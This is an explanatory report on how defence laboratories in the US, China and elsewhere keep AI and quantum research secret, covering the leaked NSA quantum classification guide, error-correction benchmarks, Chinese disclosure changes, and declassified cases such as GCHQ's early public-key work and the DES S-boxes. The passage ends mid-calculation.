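# Defence laboratories and the secrecy of military research in AI and quantum technology

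## What defence laboratories do and how their research becomes secret

A defence laboratory is a research body that a state owns, runs or mainly funds for military or intelligence purposes. Defence laboratories developed radar and nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. Many now work on artificial intelligence (AI) and on quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of single atoms, electrons and particles of light to compute, communicate and measure. Some of this research appears in ordinary scientific journals. Secrecy rules keep much of the rest from being published, so outsiders cannot tell what a laboratory is working on, what resources it is using, or how far it has got. In this report, "opacity" refers to that condition.

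Secrecy matters because outsiders have to make decisions despite it. Forecasters use published results to estimate when a quantum computer will be able to break today's encryption. Governments decide how hard to compete based on guesses about their rivals, and regulators write rules for systems they may never see. All of them know only the published frontier, the most advanced capability made public. A secret programme may be ahead of that frontier, and its hidden lead is how far ahead it is in time. Outsiders cannot measure a hidden lead directly, so their decisions depend heavily on how reliable the indirect evidence is.

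### The laboratories

The United States has the best-documented system. Each armed service has its own laboratories, including the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Naval Research Laboratory and the Army Research Laboratory. Congress designated 20 science and technology laboratories in a defence law of December 2021, according to the Naval Postgraduate School. These laboratories work in many fields, and quantum research is only one of them. After Congress authorised quantum research centres in the 2020 defence act, each military department gave that title to its existing research laboratory, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Defense Primer* (2026).

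Besides running its own laboratories, the government funds defence research at institutions that are only partly its own. Federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do government work under contract. University-affiliated research centres, such as the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, are non-profit bodies whose specialities the Department of Defense, on its *Science and Technology Reinvention Laboratories Locations Map*, describes as tailored to its long-term needs. Ordinary university departments also take defence money, and a single campus can host both open and restricted work. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, give the example of Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. Its policy requires that researchers be free to publish by default, and it sends most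 restricted work to "semi-autonomous units" outside the academic departments. The departments' papers would therefore include a great deal of military-funded science but little of the restricted work.

The Department of Energy owns the nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Contractors run all three. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the laboratories study ageing warheads through simulations and through experiments in which giant X-ray machines film mock materials as they implode. That work is why the department's laboratories own some of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

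The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, has an unusually open laboratory, the Laboratory for Physical Sciences, which it founded in 1957 with the University of Maryland. The NSA (2020) says the laboratory's purpose is research "to prevent technological surprise". Since 1995 the laboratory has funded outside quantum computing research in partnership with the Army Research Office, the Army's main funder of university science. Its *Solid State & Quantum Physics* page lists programmes on superconducting circuits, silicon devices and trapped ions. In June 2026 the partners launched QuantumEAGLe, an initiative with the quantum industry. *NSA, DEVCOM Army Research Office Launch QuantumEAGLe Initiative* (Ligon, 2026) quotes the laboratory's chief, Liji Samuel, calling it "a significant expansion of NSA's quantum computing efforts". The public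 announcements cover how to build better quantum computers but leave out what a codebreaking agency would do with them.

Some of the most influential bodies own no laboratories. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was founded in 1958 in response to the first Soviet satellite. It has a little over 200 government employees, about 100 of them programme managers who stay three to five years. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it performs no research itself and works mainly through contracts with companies, universities, non-profit bodies and federal laboratories. Contracting spreads knowledge of a programme across many employers, which makes the programme harder to conceal completely, though each contractor may know only its own part.

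China's system has fewer independent parts and is far less documented. The Academy of Military Sciences is the highest research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Around 2018, Huang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that it had drawn 120 researchers from across the military to develop uses for AI and quantum technology. The National University of Defense Technology, also a PLA body, combines officer education with research on supercomputers. In January 2026, the trade outlet C4 Defence relayed a report in China's official *Science and Technology Daily* that the university's supercomputing laboratory had more than ten experimental quantum cyber tools under development. C4 Defence's *The Chinese People's Liberation Army Enhances Its Quantum Warfare Capabilities* (2026) adds that many were already on trial in frontline missions. The claim deserves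 caution because a state that hides its real programmes can also advertise weak ones, and outsiders cannot tell from the report which is happening.

A third group is state-owned companies. The largest in this field is China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a conglomerate of defence electronics institutes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined Chinese military contracts for AI. It found that 11 of the 15 organisations with the most awards were state-owned enterprises or defence-affiliated research institutions, and that China Electronics Technology Group was the leading firm.

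Other states have similar arrangements on a smaller scale. Britain has the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a Ministry of Defence agency whose best-known site is at Porton Down. India's Defence Research and Development Organisation runs several dozen laboratories and in 2020 opened small ones for AI and for quantum technology, staffed by scientists under 35. Krelina (2025), in *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*, quotes the Indian defence ministry as expecting quantum technology to have a "disruptive impact on modern-day warfare".

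### How research becomes secret

Classification is the most familiar way for research to become secret. In the United States, an authorised official assigns information one of three levels according to the harm that disclosure could do: confidential for damage to national security, secret for serious damage, and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. Agencies write classification guides, internal lists of which facts about a programme are classified and at what level, so that staff don't have to judge every document afresh. The NSA has one for quantum computing. Information about nuclear weapons design, by contrast, is secret under the Atomic Energy Act from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless officials decide to release it.

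A security clearance does not give its holder access to everything classified at that level. Agencies put sensitive programmes into compartments, which limit access to named people, whatever their clearance. A few programmes are so closely held that the government does not acknowledge they exist. A senior official with a top-secret clearance may therefore say in good faith that a programme does not exist, but this testimony is evidence only about the compartments that official can enter.

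Physically separate networks support the written secrecy rules. The Pentagon runs an unclassified network connected to the internet, a second network for secret material and a third for top-secret material, and the latter two have no connection to outside networks. After a contractor allegedly gave a personal AI agent access to the unclassified network, the former NSA hacker Jake Williams warned that unclassified details can reveal classified facts when combined (International Business Times UK, *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, 2026). Analysts outside government also combine details in this way, which gives agencies a reason to withhold details that look harmless.

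Classification covers information the government owns or controls, but other rules reach further. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A laboratory may therefore need a licence before a foreign colleague can read a design file. The rule exempts published work and most basic university research, so it restricts the sharing of know-how more than the sharing of results.

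Patent secrecy can apply to inventors who have never taken government money. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency asks.

Commercial confidentiality also keeps research secret, and it needs no official decision. Companies protect trade secrets, bind their staff with non-disclosure agreements and choose when to release their best models or machines. When a company works for a defence ministry, commercial and official secrecy overlap. Records of the American military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI became public in September 2026 only because the news outlet The Intercept had sued for them, according to *AI Giants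 Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Both kinds of secrecy also apply to the Genesis Mission, an American programme to apply AI to scientific research. Its founding order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires outside partners to comply with classification and export-control rules and the Energy Secretary to write policies to protect trade secrets.

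### Qubits, codebreaking and computing capacity

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses quantum bits, or qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Describing the joint state of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, about a thousand for ten qubits and over a million for twenty. Measuring the qubits yields just one result and destroys the superposition, so a quantum computer cannot simply try every answer at the same time and read off the right one. A useful quantum algorithm must make the wrong answers mostly cancel out before measurement.

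Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, does this for a problem that matters to every intelligence agency. Much public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely over the internet, relies on the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. Shor turned the recovery into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for instance, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Half of 4 is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50, which share the factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15. For the enormous numbers in real encryption, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the pattern's length in a practical time, but a large enough quantum computer could find it. A variant of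 the method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other main type now in use.

The obstacle is noise. Stray heat or vibration corrupts qubits, so a long calculation fails well before it ends. Quantum error correction spreads one unit of information over many hardware qubits, called physical qubits, so that the machine can detect and repair faults as they arise. Together, the physical qubits act as one reliable logical qubit. Krelina explains that the most common schemes need hundreds to thousands of physical qubits for each logical one. In December 2024 Google reported a logical qubit that grew more reliable as its engineers added physical qubits, which any large machine will need to do. A quantum computer able to break the public-key encryption now in use is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC. How close a laboratory is to building one depends on error rates as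 much as on the number of qubits, so an outsider who learned the qubit count of a secret machine would still not know what it could do.

A cryptographically relevant quantum computer would also give its owner an unusual reason to keep it secret. Spies can already collect encrypted messages and store them until a machine exists to read them. If the targets learned of the machine, they would hurry to change their encryption, and new messages would stop being readable.

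Besides codebreaking, quantum technology includes sensors that measure time, gravity and magnetic fields very precisely and could guide a submarine or an aircraft without satellite signals. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considers them the most mature military application of quantum technology. Hidden progress is less of a problem with sensors than with codebreaking, because a somewhat better sensor has a less sudden effect than a broken cipher.

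In AI, the scarce resource is computing capacity. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers over large amounts of text and other data, which takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. They then need more chips to run the finished model for its users. Analysts compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 50,000 American homes. A leading AI developer has to buy and power a great deal of equipment, whereas a quantum experiment with a few hundred qubits fits in a room.

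### Where the leading work happens

The most capable AI models come from companies, and defence bodies adapt them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon provides half of all federal research money but relies increasingly on technology that companies developed for commercial markets. In AI, this reliance is almost complete. In May 2026 the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their systems on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* release mentions lawful operational use but gives little detail about it. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Anthropic had been the first AI company with models on those networks but was not among the eight because of a dispute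 over limits on military use.

That dispute is good evidence that the capability lies with companies rather than the Pentagon. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other companies' models. Its research chief, Emil Michael, conceded that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that it responded by signing up several suppliers. If the department had a comparable model of its own, it would presumably have used that instead. It could still have one inside a tight compartment, however, because ordinary military users would not have had access to it. Vincent also quotes an anonymous official who says that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a commercial assistant. That complaint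 concerns an unclassified platform with few features switched on, and it is more relevant to procurement than to secret research.

The weapons laboratories follow the same pattern. In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory arranged to run OpenAI models on Venado, then the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer, and to move the machine to a classified network it shares with Livermore and Sandia. The Genesis Mission extends this approach to the whole Department of Energy. President Trump's order of November 2025 compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which had to develop the bombs itself, Genesis can use technology that companies have already built. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the department's partners. FedScoop reported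 in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that industry was contributing computing time and access to models.

The government contributes data and problems that no company has. According to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, seven of the Genesis Mission's 26 research challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. One of them would have AI search decades of records from classified experiments and weapons tests. The secret part of military AI is therefore probably the uses and the data, including any training on classified material, more than the underlying model. Any hidden lead in general capability is more likely to be inside the companies, which hold new models back for months before releasing them.

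The US government has funded quantum computing from the start, and it plays a larger part there than in AI, though the difference is one of degree. The NSA and the Army were paying for research before any company had a quantum processor to sell, and they have continued ever since. Under a 2024 law, DARPA also runs a benchmarking initiative that tests whether current designs could lead to a useful machine. Companies such as Google and IBM build many of the leading American machines, and the Congressional Research Service says that the commercial sector drives many of the advances. But because the government has long funded the field and employs its own experts who can judge the results, it could move a promising line of work into secret programmes without having to catch up first.

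In China the state is the main actor in quantum research. Its investment dates from 2001, when a national basic research programme set up a key laboratory of quantum information in Hefei under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's principal scientific body. CSIS's *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement* traces more than 20 years of persistent funding from that point. Chinese AI looks more like American AI, with companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba building the best-known models. Observers can therefore try out Chinese AI products, but for quantum computing they depend much more on what state institutions decide to publish.

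### What an empty search is worth

Most searches for secret programmes find nothing. Whether that should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to notice a real programme, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on it. Let *p* be the probability that a programme exists, as judged before the search, and let *m* be the chance that the search would miss a real one. Assume no false alarms, so that where there is no programme the search always comes up empty. After an empty search the probability that the programme exists is

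*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

With a prior probability of 10%, if a search finds nothing but would miss a real programme 20% of the time, the formula gives 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2%. If the search would miss a real programme 90% of the time, the result is 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9%, so the searcher has learned almost nothing.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 50% and trusts the better search still ends at about 17%, so two careful people can reasonably disagree about what the same lack of evidence shows. The chance of a miss also differs between the two technologies. A search of satellite images and electricity records might well find a giant AI data centre but would probably overlook a quantum laboratory in the basement of an already fenced building.

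Several empty searches are stronger evidence that a programme doesn't exist than one empty search only if they could have failed for different reasons. Two independent searches that each miss 20% of real programmes would together miss 4%, and would lower the probability that the programme exists from the 10% prior to less than half a percent. But if the searches covered scientific journals and budget documents, and a single classification decision had removed the programme from both, the second search would add nothing and the probability would stay at about 2%, as it was after the first.

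## What secrecy rules and leaked documents reveal

One classification decision can remove a programme from several public sources at once, so it helps to know how officials make these decisions. The rules they follow are usually secret too. The main exception is a guide that the NSA (2011) wrote for its own quantum computing research. The guide was top secret until Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it.

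### The NSA's rules for quantum research

The guide came from the Laboratory for Physical Sciences, the NSA's comparatively open laboratory in Maryland. It covers research and preliminary planning but explicitly excludes any large-scale programme to build a codebreaking machine, so even reading it in full cannot settle whether such a programme existed.

The agency wanted to know whether anyone could build a useful quantum computer in a reasonable time and what it could do against codes, and to find encryption that would withstand one. It considered much of the field so basic that openly published research was the best way to pursue it, and relied on open programmes for new ideas and for training future researchers.

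The guide gives three reasons for classifying the rest. The first is to keep adversaries from learning what the NSA thinks of large-scale quantum computing and whether it plans to build a machine. The second is to help the agency track adversaries' own progress, presumably because a rival who knew what the NSA was watching for could hide it. The third is to protect American systems from foreign quantum attacks.

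The guide classifies as at least secret any finding that quantum computing is or is not useful for codebreaking, and any decision not to fund a particular classified project. It is unusual to protect an opinion this closely, but an adversary who learned that the NSA had given up on quantum codebreaking could postpone paying for new encryption, and one who learned that the agency was optimistic would hurry to adopt it. The agency also worried about false impressions. It classified more ambitious research partly because the work "might imply, rightly or wrongly, serious intent" to build a codebreaking machine.

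Under the guide's strictest rule, the existence or non-existence of any NSA plan to build a codebreaking quantum computer is top secret. The rule has to cover both cases because, if the agency denied having a plan whenever it had none, a refusal to comment would confirm that it had one. Since the NSA gives the same answer either way, asking it cannot reveal a real programme, and its silence does not change the probability that one exists.

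If the NSA changes its view of how soon a codebreaking machine could exist, or what it would take to build, the classification of that change depends on its cause. A change that results from open research is unclassified, although staff must mark it for official use only, and the agency's analysis of the breakthrough is normally classified. If the change results from classified research, the fact that it happened is secret and the details are top secret. The NSA can therefore acknowledge public progress much more easily than its own. An official who truthfully says that published work has shortened the timetable may still be omitting a second, classified reason.

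The agency treats mathematics in a similar way. It is unclassified that quantum computers could break today's main public-key systems, because this is widely known. If the NSA found a weakness in a design that outsiders still trusted, the finding would be classified secret or higher. The agency can also decide case by case to protect a better quantum algorithm that comes out of unclassified research it has funded. Google has since decided on its own to withhold the circuits for one attack. A better algorithm can matter as much as better hardware, because it reduces the size of the machine an attacker needs.

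NSA work on special materials for open research is unclassified as long as it does not require special production facilities. Building such facilities for a codebreaking machine is secret, because a plant would reveal a commitment beyond basic research. The NSA evidently expected rivals to look for physical traces as well as documents.

### The 2011 limits and today's machines

The guide divides quantum computing research into Level A, which is unclassified, and Level B, which is classified. In 2011 a project became classified if it reached any of these limits:

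- a detailed engineering design of 51 or more physical qubits
- a working, high-fidelity device of 21 or more physical qubits
- three or more working logical qubits, fast and precise enough to preserve information and carry out operations between them

The numbers were secret, and so was the fact that the agency had set specific limits. The limits were well above what general-purpose quantum computers could then do. In 2011, physicists in Innsbruck set the publicly known record of 14 entangled qubits.

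Published machines are well past the 51-qubit mark. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* puts Google's Willow chip at 105 qubits and Quantinuum's Helios machine at 98. IBM and the start-up Atom Computing both announced machines with more than 1,000 qubits in 2023. However, the NSA's limit applied to detailed engineering designs, which the guide defines as designs specific enough for industrial fabrication. Companies must have such designs for their own machines, but they mostly publish performance data. Companies therefore now hold much of the knowledge that the NSA would have classified in 2011, but they have not made it public.

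The 21-qubit limit depends on quality as well as number. A device counts as high-fidelity if its error rate is near or below the threshold for error correction. Above that threshold, extra physical qubits introduce more faults than the code can repair. Below it, they make a logical qubit more reliable, and the logical error rate falls roughly in proportion to

(*p* / *p*ₜₕ)^((*d* + 1)/2)

where *p* is here the physical error rate, *p*ₜₕ is the threshold and *d* is the code distance, a measure of how much redundancy the code has. Going from distance 3 to 5 to 7 raises the exponent from 2 to 3 to 4, so each step multiplies the logical error rate by *p*/*p*ₜₕ.

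Helios is far below the threshold. Ransford, Allman and colleagues (2025), in *Helios*, measured about 8 errors in every 10,000 two-qubit operations. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, then used the machine to store logical qubits at distances 3, 5 and 7, which took 13, 37 and 73 physical qubits respectively. Each increase in distance cut the logical error rate about twelvefold on average. At distance 7 they estimated five errors per million rounds of error checking, while Live Science gives 772 per million for Willow. The estimate rests on three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from three to nine per million. *What quantum computer to buy?* (2026) describes neutral-atom machines that have used up to 448 atoms and have also operated below the threshold.

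Researchers at the Sandia weapons laboratory co-wrote the Helios paper, which shows that defence laboratory staff can publish openly about a machine with more than four times as many high-fidelity qubits as the NSA's 2011 limit.

Recent announcements about logical qubits need more careful reading, because the guide counts a logical qubit only if it can detect and correct any error affecting a single physical qubit. *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (Dasu, DeCross and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with up to 94 logical qubits on Helios. The codes could only detect errors, so the team had to discard every run in which an error appeared. IBM (2026) announced 70 logical qubits in July. Its press release calls the method error correction but describes error detection, so that result may fall outside the definition too.

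Dasu and colleagues also encoded 48 logical qubits in 80 physical ones using a code that does correct single errors. This result meets the NSA's definition and is 16 times the NSA's limit. The team still had to discard runs with errors that the code could detect but not correct, and about 62% of runs survived a cycle of correction. At that rate, fewer than one run in a hundred would survive ten cycles. Helios can hold 48 lightly protected logical qubits or one well-protected one, but codebreaking would require many well-protected ones at once.

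According to the guide, the NSA expected its limits to change with achievements in the open community, so the point at which research became classified would rise as published work advanced. Today's limits are presumably much higher. Comparing new machines with the 2011 figures shows how far open research has come, but it can't show that the open field has caught up with the NSA, because the figures don't measure the agency's progress since then.

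The NSA has probably replaced the 2011 guide by now. According to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022), the agency was merging 150 guides, containing 3,500 decisions, into four, and it expected to finish in 2024. No newer version of the quantum rules is public. Most of the classified items in the 2011 guide have a secrecy period of 25 years, so the NSA's internal assessments from that year are not due for release before 2036.

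### The leaked budget

Other documents from Snowden show that the NSA was trying to build a quantum computer at about that time. Rich and Gellman (2014) reported in the Washington Post article *NSA seeks to build quantum computer that could crack most types of encryption* that this work was part of a $79.7 million research programme called Penetrating Hard Targets. Much of it took place under classified contracts at a laboratory in College Park, Maryland. Some experiments ran inside large shielded rooms that block electromagnetic noise.

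The budget text describes a more modest effort than the headlines did. The passages in The Washington Post's *CBJB Quantum Excerpts* (2014) describe basic research to determine "if, and how" engineers could build a quantum computer useful for codebreaking. The goal for fiscal year 2013 was complete control of two semiconductor qubits and a technique that uses timed pulses to cancel noise. The $79.7 million was for the whole programme, which had other purposes too, and the excerpts do not show how much went to quantum research. PBS NewsHour's *NSA aims to build quantum computer that could crack world's encryptions* (2014) nonetheless reported that the agency was investing nearly $80 million in building the machine.

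The Post's article also seems to misdescribe a second NSA project, Owning the Net. It describes the project as using quantum research to develop attacks on factoring-based encryption such as RSA, but the published excerpt refers to attacks on quantum key distribution, in which two parties create a shared encryption key by exchanging particles of light. Such attacks can exploit flaws in the communication equipment and do not need a large quantum computer.

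Rich and Gellman concluded that the NSA seemed no closer to success than other researchers. One internal document described a focus that had narrowed from the whole world to the European Union and Switzerland, and the reporters inferred that the agency considered itself roughly level with laboratories there. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, told them the NSA was unlikely to be far ahead without anybody knowing. His MIT colleague Seth Lloyd thought the machine the agency wanted was at least five years away.

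The two-qubit goal is the best evidence for their conclusion. The NSA stated it in a document that was written to justify its spending to Congress and that it expected to stay secret, so it had little reason to understate its progress. The goal also shows that the classification limits are poor evidence of achievement, because the agency had set a limit of 21 high-fidelity qubits when, as far as the leaked documents show, it was still hoping to control two.

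But the Post published only three pages of excerpts, with many omissions, and semiconductor qubits were only one of several approaches to building a quantum computer. A tightly compartmented programme might not have appeared in any file that Snowden could copy. The assessment of rivals also looks outdated, because it singled out Europe, yet China launched the world's first quantum communication satellite in 2016.

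### No public guide for AI

The NSA's quantum guide has no public equivalent for AI research. Public documents show that such guides exist, but not what they contain. The Department of Defense's 2022 review mentions one for Project Maven, which began by using AI to analyse drone footage, and another for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office. When the centre's staff began writing theirs in 2019, they searched the department's database and found that only Maven's guide dealt thoroughly with AI. Neither guide appears to have been released.

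The Pentagon considered a single AI guide for the whole department but decided this was not feasible because the technology was changing too quickly and the projects were too varied. The review instead recommended general principles, with some AI rules added to individual programmes' guides. The department had 1,810 guides at the time.

This difference from quantum computing is partly technical. The NSA could set limits by counting qubits and measuring their errors, but the review notes that the secrecy of an AI system's output, or even of its existence, may not correspond to that of its data or algorithms. For example, an image-recognition system built from published code and ordinary photographs could be secret because of what it looks for. AI may therefore have no single limit that a leak could reveal.

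DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024) reported that a Pentagon task force was writing a classification guide for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The task force's head, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, feared that the models would worsen the old problem of unclassified details adding up to a secret, because they work so quickly and have access to so much information. Another team was drafting guidelines for the rest of the government. Neither document appears to have been published. A public notice from the government's Information Security Oversight Office, ISOO (2026), covers the use of AI tools with classified information but does not specify which AI research is secret.

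The Pentagon withholds some AI information that may not be classified, so classification rules do not cover everything it keeps from the public. In December 2018 the Department of Defense (2018) exempted technical and programme information about Project Maven from public records requests under a law that protects "critical infrastructure security information", a category separate from classification.

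### China's growing secrecy

No comparable Chinese guide is public either. The evidence for China comes mainly from changes in what its institutions disclose. In January 2025 the Ministry of Science and Technology replaced the descriptive names of most of its departments with numbers. According to the Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem on Innovation and Security* (2025), the Strategic Planning Department became Department 1. *Greater secrecy in science and tech makes China’s progress harder to decipher*, from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, identifies Department 1 as the former Department of Basic Research. Specialists disagree even on this simple point, so the new names are evidently making the ministry harder to follow.

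Even less is known about the body above the ministry, the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Communist Party created in 2023 to set research strategy. South China Morning Post's *Mystery around China’s new science and tech body a sign of secrecy* reported that the commission's first meeting was known only from a brief mention on the ministry's website. Two years later, the Hoover Institution counted only three officially named members. The government has never published its science plan for 2021 to 2035. It also broke with precedent by not publishing the five-year plan for scientific innovation that began in 2021.

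Chinese analysts gave the South China Morning Post mostly defensive reasons for the secrecy, citing fear of espionage and the alarm that publicity for the Made in China 2025 industrial plan had caused in Washington. Both reasons would apply whether Chinese laboratories were ahead or behind, so the secrecy is weak evidence of a hidden lead.

The restrictions also apply to scientists. A longer MERICS study of Chinese quantum technology reports that institutions hold the passports of "strategic scientists" and release them only under strict conditions. Pan Jianwei, the leading figure in Chinese quantum research, took his doctorate in Vienna and is now reportedly unable to travel abroad. The study bases its passport claim on a 2024 newspaper report about travel curbs on state workers in general, so losing a passport does not mean that a scientist has made a secret discovery. Still, the curbs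 remove chances for foreign colleagues to learn about unpublished work through informal conversation. At a 2024 MERICS meeting with about 20 Europe-based quantum researchers, some participants called China's programme a "black box".

Since 2020, China has also required companies to get government approval to export quantum encryption technology. Therule also covers technology for cooling below 6 kelvin (about −267°C), which most superconducting quantum computers need. Beijing considers these technologies sensitive, but China doesn't lead in all of them. It has the world's largest quantum communication network, which gives it encryption technology worth protecting, but a Beijing research academy was still buying Finnish refrigeration machines in 2022.

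Two changes in Chinese law have made it riskier to share information that is not formally secret. According to the Hoover Institution, a 2023 revision of the Counterespionage Law extended the definition of espionage from state secrets to any documents, data or items related to national security and interests. In February 2024 China's legislature revised the state secrets law, which now also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", matters that are not state secrets but could have adverse effects if leaked. Because both categories are vague, cautious officials are likely to withhold harmless information along with anything important. A breakthrough is therefore a possible explanation when Chinese data disappear, but often not the most likely one.

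Secrecy is also hard to enforce. In February 2025 several social media posts discussed Huawei's progress in AI chips. MERICS found that many had disappeared by March, but analysts had already had time to read them. Michael Frank of CSIS, an American think tank, told the South China Morning Post that a commission can easily keep its meeting notes secret, but it is much harder to conceal the work of a whole country's researchers, universities and companies.

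## How far ahead secret research has been in declassified cases

Agencies occasionally release old research that still carries its original dates. If outsiders later made the same discovery independently, the gap between the two dates shows how far ahead the secret research was. This gap is usually shorter than the time the agency kept the discovery secret, because an agency can keep its work classified for decades after outsiders have caught up.

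### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption before the academics who became famous for it. In the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage the huge quantities of secret keys their communications needed. James Ellis, who worked in the part of GCHQ that protected British communications, assumed like everyone else that two people had to share a secret before they could communicate securely. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that a wartime Bell Telephone report changed his mind. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, so an eavesdropper would hear only noise. Ellis realised that the same principle could in theory protect written messages, as long as the recipient took part in the encryption. He wrote a secret report on the idea in January 1970 but had no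 practical way to carry it out.

Clifford Cocks found a method of non-secret encryption in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. He worked it out at home overnight, and he says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that he hadn't realised how many colleagues had already failed. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes the method. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers and sends out only their product, *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N*, divides by *N* and transmits the remainder.

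With the primes 5 and 7, for example, *N* is 35 and the message 12 becomes 3. The recipient uses the primes to work out two decoding powers, here 5 and 3. Dividing 3⁵ by 7 leaves a remainder of 5, and dividing 3³ by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. The only number below 35 that leaves both remainders is 12, the original message. An eavesdropper would first have to factor *N*, which is easy only when *N* is small, as it is here.

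In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described RSA, a slightly more general version of GCHQ's method. GCHQ's lead was about three years and four months. The agency kept its work secret for 24 years, until December 1997. PostQuantum's *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (2026), an essay by the consultant Marin Ivezic, cites this as evidence that long secrecy is the historical norm, but anyone could read the method in the open literature for the last 20 of those years.

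The lead in key exchange was shorter and is harder to establish. In this method, two people agree publicly on a number *x*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *xᵃ*, and the other picks *b* and sends *xᵇ*. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power, so both end up with *xᵃᵇ*. An eavesdropper cannot easily calculate this if the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large number. Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ proposed a related but more cumbersome scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974), and described the simpler one in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, dated 10 August 1976. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the same method that November, but their journal had received the manuscript in June, so judging by the dated documents, the academics may have been first. Ellis says that Williamson had thought of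 the method much earlier. In the 1976 report, Williamson gave one reason for his delay, which was that he had "come to doubt the whole theory".

GCHQ gained little from being first. Ellis had hoped to save money on distributing keys, but the agency concluded that the hardware would cost too much. Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier accepts that GCHQ discovered the mathematics first but argues that it never understood the significance. The reports by Cocks and Williamson support this view, since they deal only with keeping messages secret and never mention digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The MIT team put digital signatures in the title of its paper.

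GCHQ also missed a different kind of public-key encryption. In October 1977 Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented a scheme based on the knapsack problem, which involves working out which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Ellis concedes that nobody in the "closed community" had anticipated it. The scheme turned out to be weak, so GCHQ lost little, but open researchers were by then having ideas that the agency had not had.

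### A secret technique behind a public standard

In 1972 the US National Bureau of Standards decided that businesses needed a standard way to encrypt data. It turned to the NSA for help because hardly anyone else had serious expertise. IBM submitted the design that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The whole algorithm was public, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen the S-boxes, the lookup tables that scramble small groups of bits. Many outsiders suspected that the tables contained a hidden weakness.

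Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team that designed DES, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had known since 1974 about an attack now called differential cryptanalysis and had secretly strengthened the cipher against it. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen pattern of bits. DES mixes the secret key into both messages in the same way, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. The attacker can then predict, with some probability, how the difference will change over the cipher's 16 rounds. A pair that comes out as predicted reveals part of the key.

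IBM chose the S-boxes to keep those probabilities low. Under one of its rules, each S-box that the difference passes through reduces the attacker's chances to a quarter or less. The best pattern that outsiders later found passes through three S-boxes in every second round, and it survives each time with a probability of

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 ≈ 0.0043

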